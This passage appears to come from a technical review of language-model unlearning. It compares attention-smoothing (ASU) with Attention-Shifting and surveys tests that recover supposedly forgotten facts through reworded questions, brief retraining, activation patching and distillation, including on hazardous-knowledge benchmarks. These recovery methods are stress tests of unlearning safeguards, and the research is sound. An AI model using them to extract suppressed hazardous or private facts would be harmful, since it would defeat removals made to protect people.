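| News, original | 57.9 | 64.4 | -99.8 | 55.5 |
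| News, retrained | 20.2 | 32.8 | 0 | 56.0 |
| News, ASU | 8.8 | 46.8 | 59.6 | 52.2 |
| Books, original | 99.7 | 47.1 | -57.3 | 69.1 |
| Books, retrained | 14.4 | 30.3 | 0 | 68.7 |
| Books, ASU | 5.3 | 28.6 | -51.0 | 62.5 |

On news articles, ASU cut word-for-word recall to less than half the retrained model's level but closed only about 56 per cent of the gap in knowledge. The model still answered many questions about articles it could no longer recite.

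For books, by contrast, knowledge recall fell slightly below the retrained model's, so ASU seems to have removed about as much as it should. It also made the model lose some knowledge of the retained material.

Yet the membership signal for books barely moved. The model no longer recited the text, but it still predicted it unusually well. Because the test supplies the true wording throughout, it can detect a preference too weak to make the model write the passage unaided. None of the other methods solved this problem either. Even gradient ascent, which left the model with no measurable knowledge of the retained books, only reached about -24 on this test.

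For news, the signal changed direction. If $A$ is one half for the retrained model, a score of 59.6 means a forget passage looks less familiar than an unseen one about 80 per cent of the time. An outsider could use this difference to identify the forget passages almost as well as if they looked too familiar. The GD variant came closer to zero, at 22.8, but lost more knowledge of the retained articles.

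### Real people

For a test closer to a real unlearning request, Zare Zade and colleagues chose a small group of real people about whom Llama-3-8B-Instruct had learned facts well in its original training. They used the model's answers about these people as the forget set, and some of its answers about comparable people as the retain set.

ASU raised FE from 36.83 to 79.60. It lowered MU, which is calculated here from questions about the comparable people, from 61.38 to 55.76. The paper claims that ASU beat every other method on both scores, but DPO had a higher FE of 83.48. DPO's MU was only 3.28, because the model trained with it had learned to refuse questions about everyone.

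That collapse in utility was narrower than the score implies, since DPO still got 72.18 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The original model got 75.51, ASU 68.84 and the GD variant of ASU 63.91. The retain set contained nothing to protect the model's arithmetic, but that can't fully explain ASU's drop, because IDK-AP had similar protection and kept 73.24 per cent. IDK-AP also came close to ASU on the main scores, with an MU of 52.76 and an FE of 78.04.

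### The wrong author, fluently

One question in TOFU's 20-author task is about an author born in Astana, and the right answer is Nikolai Abilov. After gradient ascent, the model just repeats a single word. After DPO, it replies "I'm not sure about that topic." After ASU, it repeats the details in the question but names "the celebrated author Yevgeny Grinch".

This answer does well on the measures in FE, which don't penalise it for being false. It doesn't imply the truth, its words are varied, and its overlap with the correct answer comes largely from words in the question.

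The training method makes such answers likely. A flattened teacher that can't retrieve the author's name still has to spread its probability over some tokens, and the student learns the same distribution. When the student writes an answer, it picks from these tokens, so an uncertain prediction becomes a definite name. The student isn't trained to express that uncertainty in words.

Where "Yevgeny" came from is unclear. Both models trained with NPO also produced a Yevgeny, so the name may come from other things the original model learned and not from flattening itself. It could also come from a garbled description of the author, but one question isn't enough to tell.

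The answer is arguably a success, because a model that had never seen the forget set would probably invent a name too. A refusal may also reveal that there was something to remove.

For users, though, a false answer that sounds as confident as a true one is worse than a refusal, because they cannot tell that it is false. The problem is more serious when the answer is about a real person. Someone who asks for their details to be removed from a model may not be better off if it starts making up a birthplace or career for them.

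As a remedy, Zare Zade and colleagues tested combining ASU with IDK-AP so that the model also learns to refuse. On the 20-author task, this raised MU to 75.61 and FE to 86.77, better than either method alone. It only suits questions and answers, since a refusal makes little sense as the continuation of a news article.

### Moving attention away from the fact

*Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say* (Tan, Qu and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) proposes another method, Attention-Shifting, which aims to avoid invented answers. It lowers attention to selected tokens instead of flattening it everywhere. In a later paper, Zare Zade and colleagues don't compare ASU with Attention-Shifting, and they say the effect on unlearning of adjusting attention is unexplored.

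Attention-Shifting first records the original model's attention weights $a_{ij}$ on the forget set. It then reduces the weights on tokens that it classes as fact-bearing and rescales the rest so that they sum to 1:

$$\hat{a}_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij}\,(1 - c\,b_j)}{\sum_k a_{ik}\,(1 - c\,b_k)}$$

Here $b_j$ is 1 for a fact-bearing token and 0 for any other, and $c$ is the strength of the reduction, set to 0.99 in the main experiments. If a head gives 80 per cent of its attention to fact-bearing tokens, its target share for them is about 4 per cent. Setting $c$ to 1 would be the same as attention knockout in every head and layer. Unlike flattening a head's scores, this reduction can change how positions rank by attention.

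Training then adjusts small adapters, which are extra weights added to the attention layers, until the model's attention matches these targets. The original weights stay frozen. A second loss slightly strengthens attention to content words on a sample of retained text. The two losses at first push the adapters in opposing directions, so a coefficient that changes during training balances them.

For TOFU, the method identifies fact-bearing tokens by part of speech, choosing nouns, verbs and names. For messier text, it masks each token in turn and measures how much the model's uncertainty changes. The default setting suppresses about 60 per cent of the tokens in an example, so it treats most tokens as fact-bearing. Suppressing only 20 per cent was much less effective.

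The table shows the results for five TOFU authors, alongside those of three other methods that Tan and colleagues trained. ULD subtracts the predictions of a small assistant model that has learned the forget set. The original model's accuracy was 0.70 on the remaining authors and 0.83 on general knowledge.

| Method | Overlap with forgotten answers | Forgotten tokens outside top five predictions | Similarity to retrained model | Accuracy, other authors | Accuracy, general knowledge |
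|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-Shifting | 0.16 | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Gradient ascent, with retain loss | 0.15 | 0.97 | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| NPO, with retain loss | 0.16 | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| ULD | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.50 |

Models trained with Attention-Shifting forgot about as much as those trained with gradient ascent and kept more of their other knowledge. Tan and colleagues report up to 15 per cent higher accuracy than earlier methods on TOFU, and up to 10 per cent higher on TDEC, a benchmark of text that GPT-Neo models memorised in their original training. They say the method works better on TOFU because fact-bearing tokens are harder to identify in the computer code, email addresses and web links that TDEC contains. In another test, the overlap between a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model's output and the medical answers it was meant to forget fell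 by 93 to 98 per cent, while its score on the other answers changed by no more than 1.3 per cent.

The method did badly on similarity to a retrained model, the usual standard of success on TOFU. Tan and colleagues argue that this standard is wrong when false answers matter, because a refusal or silence is then better than a plausible guess. This is the opposite of the argument for accepting "Yevgeny Grinch", and the choice between them depends on whether a model should respond as if it had never learned the fact or show that it can't answer.

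GPT-4, acting as a judge, found neither reproduced nor invented facts in Attention-Shifting's answers. When the researchers reworded the questions, it classed 7 per cent of the answers as invented. By comparison, ULD answered that the author Evelyn Desmet, who comes from Brussels in TOFU, was born in London.

The answers Attention-Shifting produces are hardly proper refusals. Asked where Desmet was born, the model answers "Nobody knows"; asked about her genre, "blank"; and asked which themes Chukwu Akabueze explores in his books, "nobody." The first answer is false if taken literally, and the last makes no sense. Several of the comparison models also use "nobody" and "everybody" throughout their answers, so "nobody" may come from something in the shared training set-up rather than a learned tendency to refuse.

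In the experiments on suppression strength, with $c$ between 0.2 and 0.6, the model lost 69 to 87 per cent of its overlap with the forgotten answers, but about 60 per cent of its replies contained invented facts. That rate was still 48 per cent with $c$ at 0.8 and reached zero only at 0.99. Tan and colleagues suggest that milder suppression flattens attention and leaves the model without a clear focus, so it makes things up. ASU deliberately uses a moderate temperature to keep the teacher fluent. If this explanation is right, invented answers are a predictable result of that choice.

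The method is also less closely tied to attention than its name suggests. Accuracy on the forget set fell by 98.8 per cent with adapters on the queries and keys, which change where heads read, and by 97.9 per cent with adapters on the values, which change what heads copy. An adapter on a layer's values can't alter that layer's attention weights, so some of the forgetting may come from changing the copied information. Tan and colleagues accept that the method mainly changes the model's behaviour and doesn't guarantee the removal of every hidden trace.

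No independent replication of either method is known, so all of these results come from the teams that proposed them. Both teams tested a Llama-2-7B model trained on TOFU, but they used different forget sets and measures of success, so the published scores can't be used to tell which method works better. The team that proposed ASU also didn't record how often the model invented an answer.

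## Tests of whether the fact is still in the weights

Zare Zade and colleagues didn't try to recover lost facts in their main experiments, so the evidence on whether smoothing erases facts comes mostly from tests of other unlearning methods.

### What a recovery test can prove

Researchers use four main kinds of test. Each can mislead in its own way, whether or not the fact comes back.

| Test | What changes | Another explanation if the fact appears | What remains possible if it doesn't |
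|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrased, reversed or indirect questions | The prompt | The new question makes the answer easy to guess | Another question would work |
| Brief retraining | The weights, slightly | The model learned the fact from the new data | More or different training would work |
| Restoring components | Some weights or vectors, copied from the original model | The restored part brought the fact with it | The fact needs several parts restored together |
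| Probing internal states | Nothing, or a second model that receives the vectors | The probe learned the fact itself | The weights hold a fact that this prompt doesn't retrieve |

Comparison with a model that never learned the fact helps to rule out most of the explanations in the third column. Suppose brief retraining raises accuracy from 5 to 70 per cent in a model that has unlearned the fact, but only from 5 to 12 per cent in a model that never learned it. The retraining data can explain only a small part of the recovery, so most of it must come from something the first model had kept.

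Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, made this comparison on TOFU. They used eight methods to produce 150 unlearned versions of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, then trained them for one pass on the facts they were supposed to have lost. Among models that seemed to have forgotten the facts and had kept most of their general ability, word overlap with the right answers rose far more than in a model trained on those facts for the first time. On a score where 1 means the two increases matched perfectly, the average was 0.20, which in a single model would mean one increase was nine times the other. Many of these models had evidently kept much of the knowledge that no longer appeared in their answers. ASU was not one of the eight methods.

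### The same fact from another direction

Rewording a question is the least intrusive test because it doesn't change the model. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) introduces SUITE, a benchmark built around 25 real facts on each of four topics, including the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. A direct question names the disaster and asks, for example, how many seconds after liftoff the shuttle broke apart. A reverse question gives the 73 seconds and asks which shuttle it was. An indirect question asks for the number but refers only to "the disaster of January 1986". Each question has 15 versions, and a fact counts as forgotten only if none of them reveals it.

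The researchers first trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to unlearn the Challenger facts using only direct questions. The table shows the percentage of facts the model still revealed when asked at least one version of a question. Each fact counts for 4 percentage points. The last column gives results on the full test after unlearning with both direct and reverse questions and a more varied retain set. GradDiff combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set. JensUn trains the model to refuse, as does JensUn++, which this paper introduces.

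| Method | Direct | Direct or indirect | Reverse | Any question | Any question, after broader training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 92 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GradDiff | 0 | 12 | 8 | 16 | 4 |
| NPO | 16 | 28 | 92 | 96 | 12 |
| RMU | 4 | 80 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| JensUn | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| JensUn++ | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Paraphrasing alone revealed few facts, because the direct column already includes paraphrases absent from training. Reversing the question or leaving out the disaster's name revealed far more.

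NPO and RMU seem to fail for different reasons. NPO makes particular answers less likely, so training on direct questions would lower the probability of "73" but not of "Challenger", the answer to the reverse question. After RMU, the model still recalled facts whenever the question didn't name the disaster. Peleg and colleagues also found that RMU disrupted the model's response to every capitalised "Challenger", even in a question about the letters in the word, but not to "challenger" in lower case. In this model, RMU seems to have tied the forgetting to a token, which is a clear example of a lexical-level link.

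The figures make the reverse questions look like stronger evidence than they are, because a model that had never learned the number could still guess that Challenger was the shuttle that broke apart after liftoff. We can't measure how often such a model would guess correctly, because these facts come from the original training and there is no model retrained without them. Indirect questions are harder to guess because they ask for the detail itself, and RMU's 80 per cent is difficult to explain unless most of the facts were still in the weights.

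Smoothing could have a similar weakness that its published tests would miss. TOFU questions nearly always name the author, so a student that had learned to react to the name would seem to have forgotten the facts. ASU's version for hazardous knowledge closely resembles RMU, but its flattened target depends on the whole prompt, while RMU's is a random direction. The resemblance therefore doesn't show that ASU attaches forgetting to words, and the student may behave differently when a question leaves out the name.

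Broader training data fixed much of the problem for every method in the table except RMU. When Peleg and colleagues removed all four topics in turn from the Llama model, JensUn++ reduced the share of facts that at least one question revealed from 95 to 3 per cent. Four other methods left between 14 and 38 per cent. Adding questions in other languages and attempts to persuade the model not to refuse raised these figures by at most 2 percentage points. Suppression was therefore more reliable, but a model that refuses every version of a question may still have the answer in its weights.

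### When key words lose their effect

If unlearning often leaves a fact in place, something must stop the usual question from reaching it. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, looked for the cause in the prompt. They deleted one token at a time and measured how much less likely the model's answer became. The contribution of token $x_i$ to an answer $y$ is

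$$C(x_i, y) = \mathrm{LP}(x, y) - \mathrm{LP}(x \setminus x_i,\, y)$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $\mathrm{LP}$ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. Tokens with the largest positive contributions are the prompt's key tokens. The researchers counted the model as keeping its focus if the key tokens before and after unlearning overlapped enough.

The tests covered six combinations of methods, including gradient ascent, NPO and RMU, on Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-14B. The material came from BBC news articles, the Harry Potter books and the biology part of WMDP. In one example, a model asked about a pay rise for health workers in Scotland relied on words such as "rise" and "Scotland" to answer 6.5 per cent. After unlearning, it relied less on those words and answered 7 per cent.

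| Material | Focus kept when the answer stayed correct | Focus kept when the answer became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| News | 69.6% | 35.4% |
| Books | 49.6% | 28.2% |
| WMDP biology | 24.3% | 18.0% |

The gap also varied by method. On news, it was 57 points for one version of NPO and 10 for RMU. The gap on WMDP may be small because the test is multiple-choice, a format that Zhang and colleagues think makes the model rely less on words related to the knowledge.

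However, this comparison would probably have found a difference even if unlearning had worked entirely at the output. Zhang and colleagues found the key tokens for whatever answer each model gave, so for a forgotten fact they compared the words that supported "6.5 per cent" with the words that supported "7 per cent". Measuring how much each token contributed to the original correct answer in both models would avoid this problem.

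Deleting "Scotland" changes the vectors at every later position, so the method measures the combined effect of what attention, MLP layers and the final matrix do with the word, rather than attention weights. A loss of focus in this sense could come from weaker attention to the word or from a change in how later layers use it.

Zhang and colleagues changed only the prompt and recovered an average of 31 to 54 per cent of the apparently forgotten answers, depending on the dataset. The 54 per cent figure comes from multiple-choice questions, which a model can answer correctly by guessing. Even so, the result fits the idea that unlearning often leaves a fact in the weights but disrupts the model's ability to retrieve it when asked.

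Smoothing wasn't among the methods tested, but it is meant to cause this kind of disruption, since a flattened teacher depends less on any one word in the prompt. If other methods suppress facts without erasing them by making the model lose focus, then causing that loss of focus on purpose gives no extra reason to expect erasure.

Smoothing may be better at avoiding collapse, in which a model ignores the whole prompt and produces nonsense. Zhang and colleagues saw this when they pushed unlearning too far. They attribute it to training that penalises every token, including common words that the model needs for all text. ASU changes the model's predictions of those words much less, because its teacher still predicts them well.

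### Facts with many connections

Some facts may be harder to suppress because a model can reach them by several routes. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, tested this with the Harry Potter books and with US senators who served between 2000 and 2010. For each subject, they built a network that links people, places and events mentioned together. They then gave each prompt an entanglement score,

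$$\sum_n f_n \cdot 0.85^{\,h_n}$$

where $f_n$ is the number of times the prompt mentions the name $n$, and $h_n$ is the number of links between that name and the nearest central figure in the network. Prompts that mention more names, or names closer to the central figures, score higher.

The researchers wrote 1,200 prompts for each subject and tested four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters. Before unlearning, prompts with higher scores were more likely to get a correct answer, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. They then applied two unlearning methods. WHP, named after the paper *Who's Harry Potter?*, trains the model to continue prompts from the forget set with generic text, and it weakened the correlation to between 0.16 and 0.33. Gradient ascent with a KL loss on the retain set (GA+KL) made the correlation negative, between -0.14 and -0.25, for both subjects in all four models.

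Shah and colleagues conclude that WHP suppresses the model's answers but leaves the routes to the facts intact, while GA+KL damages those routes. Their explanation is that closely connected facts share weights, so gradient ascent changes the same weights repeatedly and does the most harm where the connections are densest.

They also rewrote prompts to raise or lower the score without changing the question. Raising low scores increased recall from 11 to 69 per cent after WHP and reduced it from 13 to 4 per cent after GA+KL. Lowering high scores reduced recall from 74 to 12 per cent after WHP and increased it from 37 to 62 per cent after GA+KL. (The row labels in the paper's table imply the opposite edits, but its text and the correlations support this reading.)

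The last figure is hard to reconcile with the claim that GA+KL comes closer to erasure. If new wording can raise recall from 37 to 62 per cent, the model still held many of the facts it had failed to give. A simpler explanation is that GA+KL trained the models to respond to names from the forget set, so prompts with more of those names caused more suppression. That would resemble RMU's response to "Challenger".

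The edits also changed more than the score. Replacing "the legislation" with the name of a bill makes a question more specific, which could help any model that still stores the answer. In contrast to the reversal, the phrasing with the highest average score, out of the four used for each prompt, increased recall after GA+KL by 5 to 17 points over the original phrasing in every model. Phrasing must therefore affect recall in some way that the score doesn't capture.

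WHP's weaker effect on the correlation may partly reflect weaker unlearning, since a model that has forgotten little will keep most of its original pattern of recall. On the senators, WHP reduced recall in the 13-billion-parameter model only from 55.5 to 50.6 per cent, while GA+KL reduced it to 29.4 per cent.

The study shows that two methods can leave different facts vulnerable even when both reduce average recall. Smoothing could produce either pattern. If a prompt contains many related names, a flattened head might have several useful positions to read from, as in the theoretical models where every token is informative. But flattening could also mix those names together and obscure the one needed to recall the fact.

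### Vectors that still carry the answer

Changing a prompt tests one route to a fact at a time. Lee, Kim and Jo developed a score for how much of a fact remains inside an unlearned model when it is given the original question. They used three versions of a model: one trained on all the authors in TOFU, one trained without the 20 authors to be forgotten, and one trained on all the authors and then made to unlearn those 20.

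The knowledgeable model first processes a question and its correct answer. At one layer, the researchers replace its vectors at the positions that predict the factual words with vectors from the model that never learned them. The knowledgeable model finishes the calculation, and the log-probability of those words falls by an average of $\Delta^{\text{ret}}_l$. They then repeat the replacement with vectors from the unlearned model and measure the new fall, $\Delta^{\text{unl}}_l$. With the two steps combined, the depth score is

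$$\frac{\sum_l \min\big(\max(\Delta^{\text{unl}}_l,\, 0),\; \Delta^{\text{ret}}_l\big)}{\sum_l \Delta^{\text{ret}}_l}$$

summed over the layers where $\Delta^{\text{ret}}_l$ is above 0.05. A score of 1 means the unlearned model's vectors reveal no more than those of the model that never learned the fact. A score of 0 means the knowledgeable model can read the answer from them as well as from its own.

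The score passed several checks. At three model sizes, a version trained without half of the forget set scored between 0.46 and 0.50. The score also separated 30 models trained with the forget set from 30 trained without it, with an AUROC of 0.97 and a best threshold of 0.77.

One model trained to refuse by replying "I don't know" scored 0.62 on yes-or-no questions but only 0.03 on people's names and 0.04 on book titles. Its vectors still contained almost all the information about the names it refused to give.

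Reading the vectors in a simpler way can miss such knowledge. Lee, Kim and Jo compared their depth score with one that converts each vector directly into token scores. For a fact whose answer was "historical fiction", the direct method suggested that a model trained with a form of DPO had erased 80 per cent of the information. The depth score was only 0.21, because the later layers of the knowledgeable model could still turn the altered vectors into the answer.

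Among the best-performing versions of the eight methods, depth ranged from 0.25 for refusal training to 0.87 for UNDIAL. NPO scored 0.62 and RMU 0.67, both below the dividing line. UNDIAL resembles ASU in that it also trains a model on an altered version of its own predictions, but it lowers the scores of chosen output tokens and doesn't change attention. Its result shows that this kind of training can remove nearly all the detectable information from the vectors.

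However, UNDIAL did very badly on membership leakage, scoring 0.09 on a scale where 1 matches a model retrained without the forget set. Its output probabilities therefore still differed greatly from that model's. ASU has a similar problem on books.

A high depth score also doesn't prove that the weights have lost a fact. ASU's flattened teacher has exactly the same weights as the original model, but it could score close to 1 if flattening stops an author's birth date from reaching the end of the prompt, because the vectors there would carry little information about the date. The score measures whether a prompt still brings the fact into the vectors that predict the answer. It can detect knowledge that the output doesn't show, but it can miss facts that are still in the weights.

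### Restoring parts and choosing where to edit

In *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024), Hong, Zou and colleagues used DPO and a form of gradient ascent with a retain loss to make LLaMA2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B unlearn ten concepts that each model had learned well. They then restored selected vectors or weights to see which would bring the knowledge back.

Lee, Kim and Jo concluded from the experiments that unlearning changed how strongly patterns in the last MLP layers responded, but not the vectors those patterns add. In the earlier formula for an MLP layer, $\sum_u g(x \cdot p_u)\, m_u$, this means $g(x \cdot p_u)$ changed and $m_u$ did not. If the vectors $m_u$ hold the fact, these models still stored it but used it less, which is suppression.

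The meaning of a restoration test depends on which part the researchers restore. To unlearn hazardous knowledge, ASU changed the MLP weights in only three layers, so copying the originals back would recreate the original model. The facts would return whether those layers had stored them or had only prepared the vectors that later layers needed. A restoration test is more informative when the restored part couldn't have supplied the fact by itself.

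The same distinction matters for choosing which weights to edit. If unlearning disrupts only the late step of recall, in which attention extracts the attribute, retraining on a few facts could bring back others, because many facts may share that step. If unlearning changes the early lookup instead, retraining may have to teach each association again.

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), by Guo, Syed and colleagues, aims for robust unlearning by locating the components involved in recall before choosing what to edit. Lee, Kim and Jo report that the study locates these components with causal tracing and uses trained probes to check for remaining knowledge. The approach depends on locating the right components, which tracing can't guarantee.

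ASU doesn't clearly belong to either category. Flattening attention in a few early layers works almost as well as flattening it in all of them, but on TOFU the student can match the teacher by changing weights in any layer, so an early disruption in the teacher could become a late correction in the student. Only the hazardous-knowledge version restricts the changes to early layers.

### The weights a student starts with

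The student's starting point may matter as much as its teacher. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained models to imitate an ideal teacher that had never encountered the unwanted information. A few steps of further training undid the unlearning. The teacher couldn't have supplied the unwanted capability, so the quick recovery must be due largely to what the student already had.

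This is the closest evidence on ASU's design, and it suggests that ASU suppresses facts rather than removing them. An ASU student starts with all the weights that store the facts. Its teacher's weights store them too, which makes the teacher less suitable than the ideal one. Once the student's predictions match the teacher's flattened ones, the forget loss stops changing the student, even if most of the stored information remains.

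Lee, Foote and colleagues then trained a student with random weights to imitate an unlearned model, the teacher. The student acquired the wanted behaviour but not the unwanted capability. It started with no stored facts and could learn only from the teacher's outputs, so knowledge that remained in the teacher's weights but didn't appear in those outputs had no direct way to reach it.

Training a large model from random weights takes a lot of compute, so the researchers also proposed a compromise called UNDO. They copy an unlearned model, add noise to the copy's weights and train the copy to imitate the unlearned model. The noise partly damages what the weights store, and the training rebuilds only the behaviour that the unlearned model shows. They report that this also made unlearning more robust on WMDP.

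A finished ASU student could serve as the teacher in the same procedure. If brief retraining brought facts back in the original student but not in the fresh or noised one, the original must have kept them in its starting weights. The new student could still learn anything ASU failed to suppress, such as the answers about news articles that the model still gave. It could also learn weaker traces of the facts from the teacher's probabilities, since a flattened teacher that doesn't output the right month may still give it a slightly higher probability than the other months.
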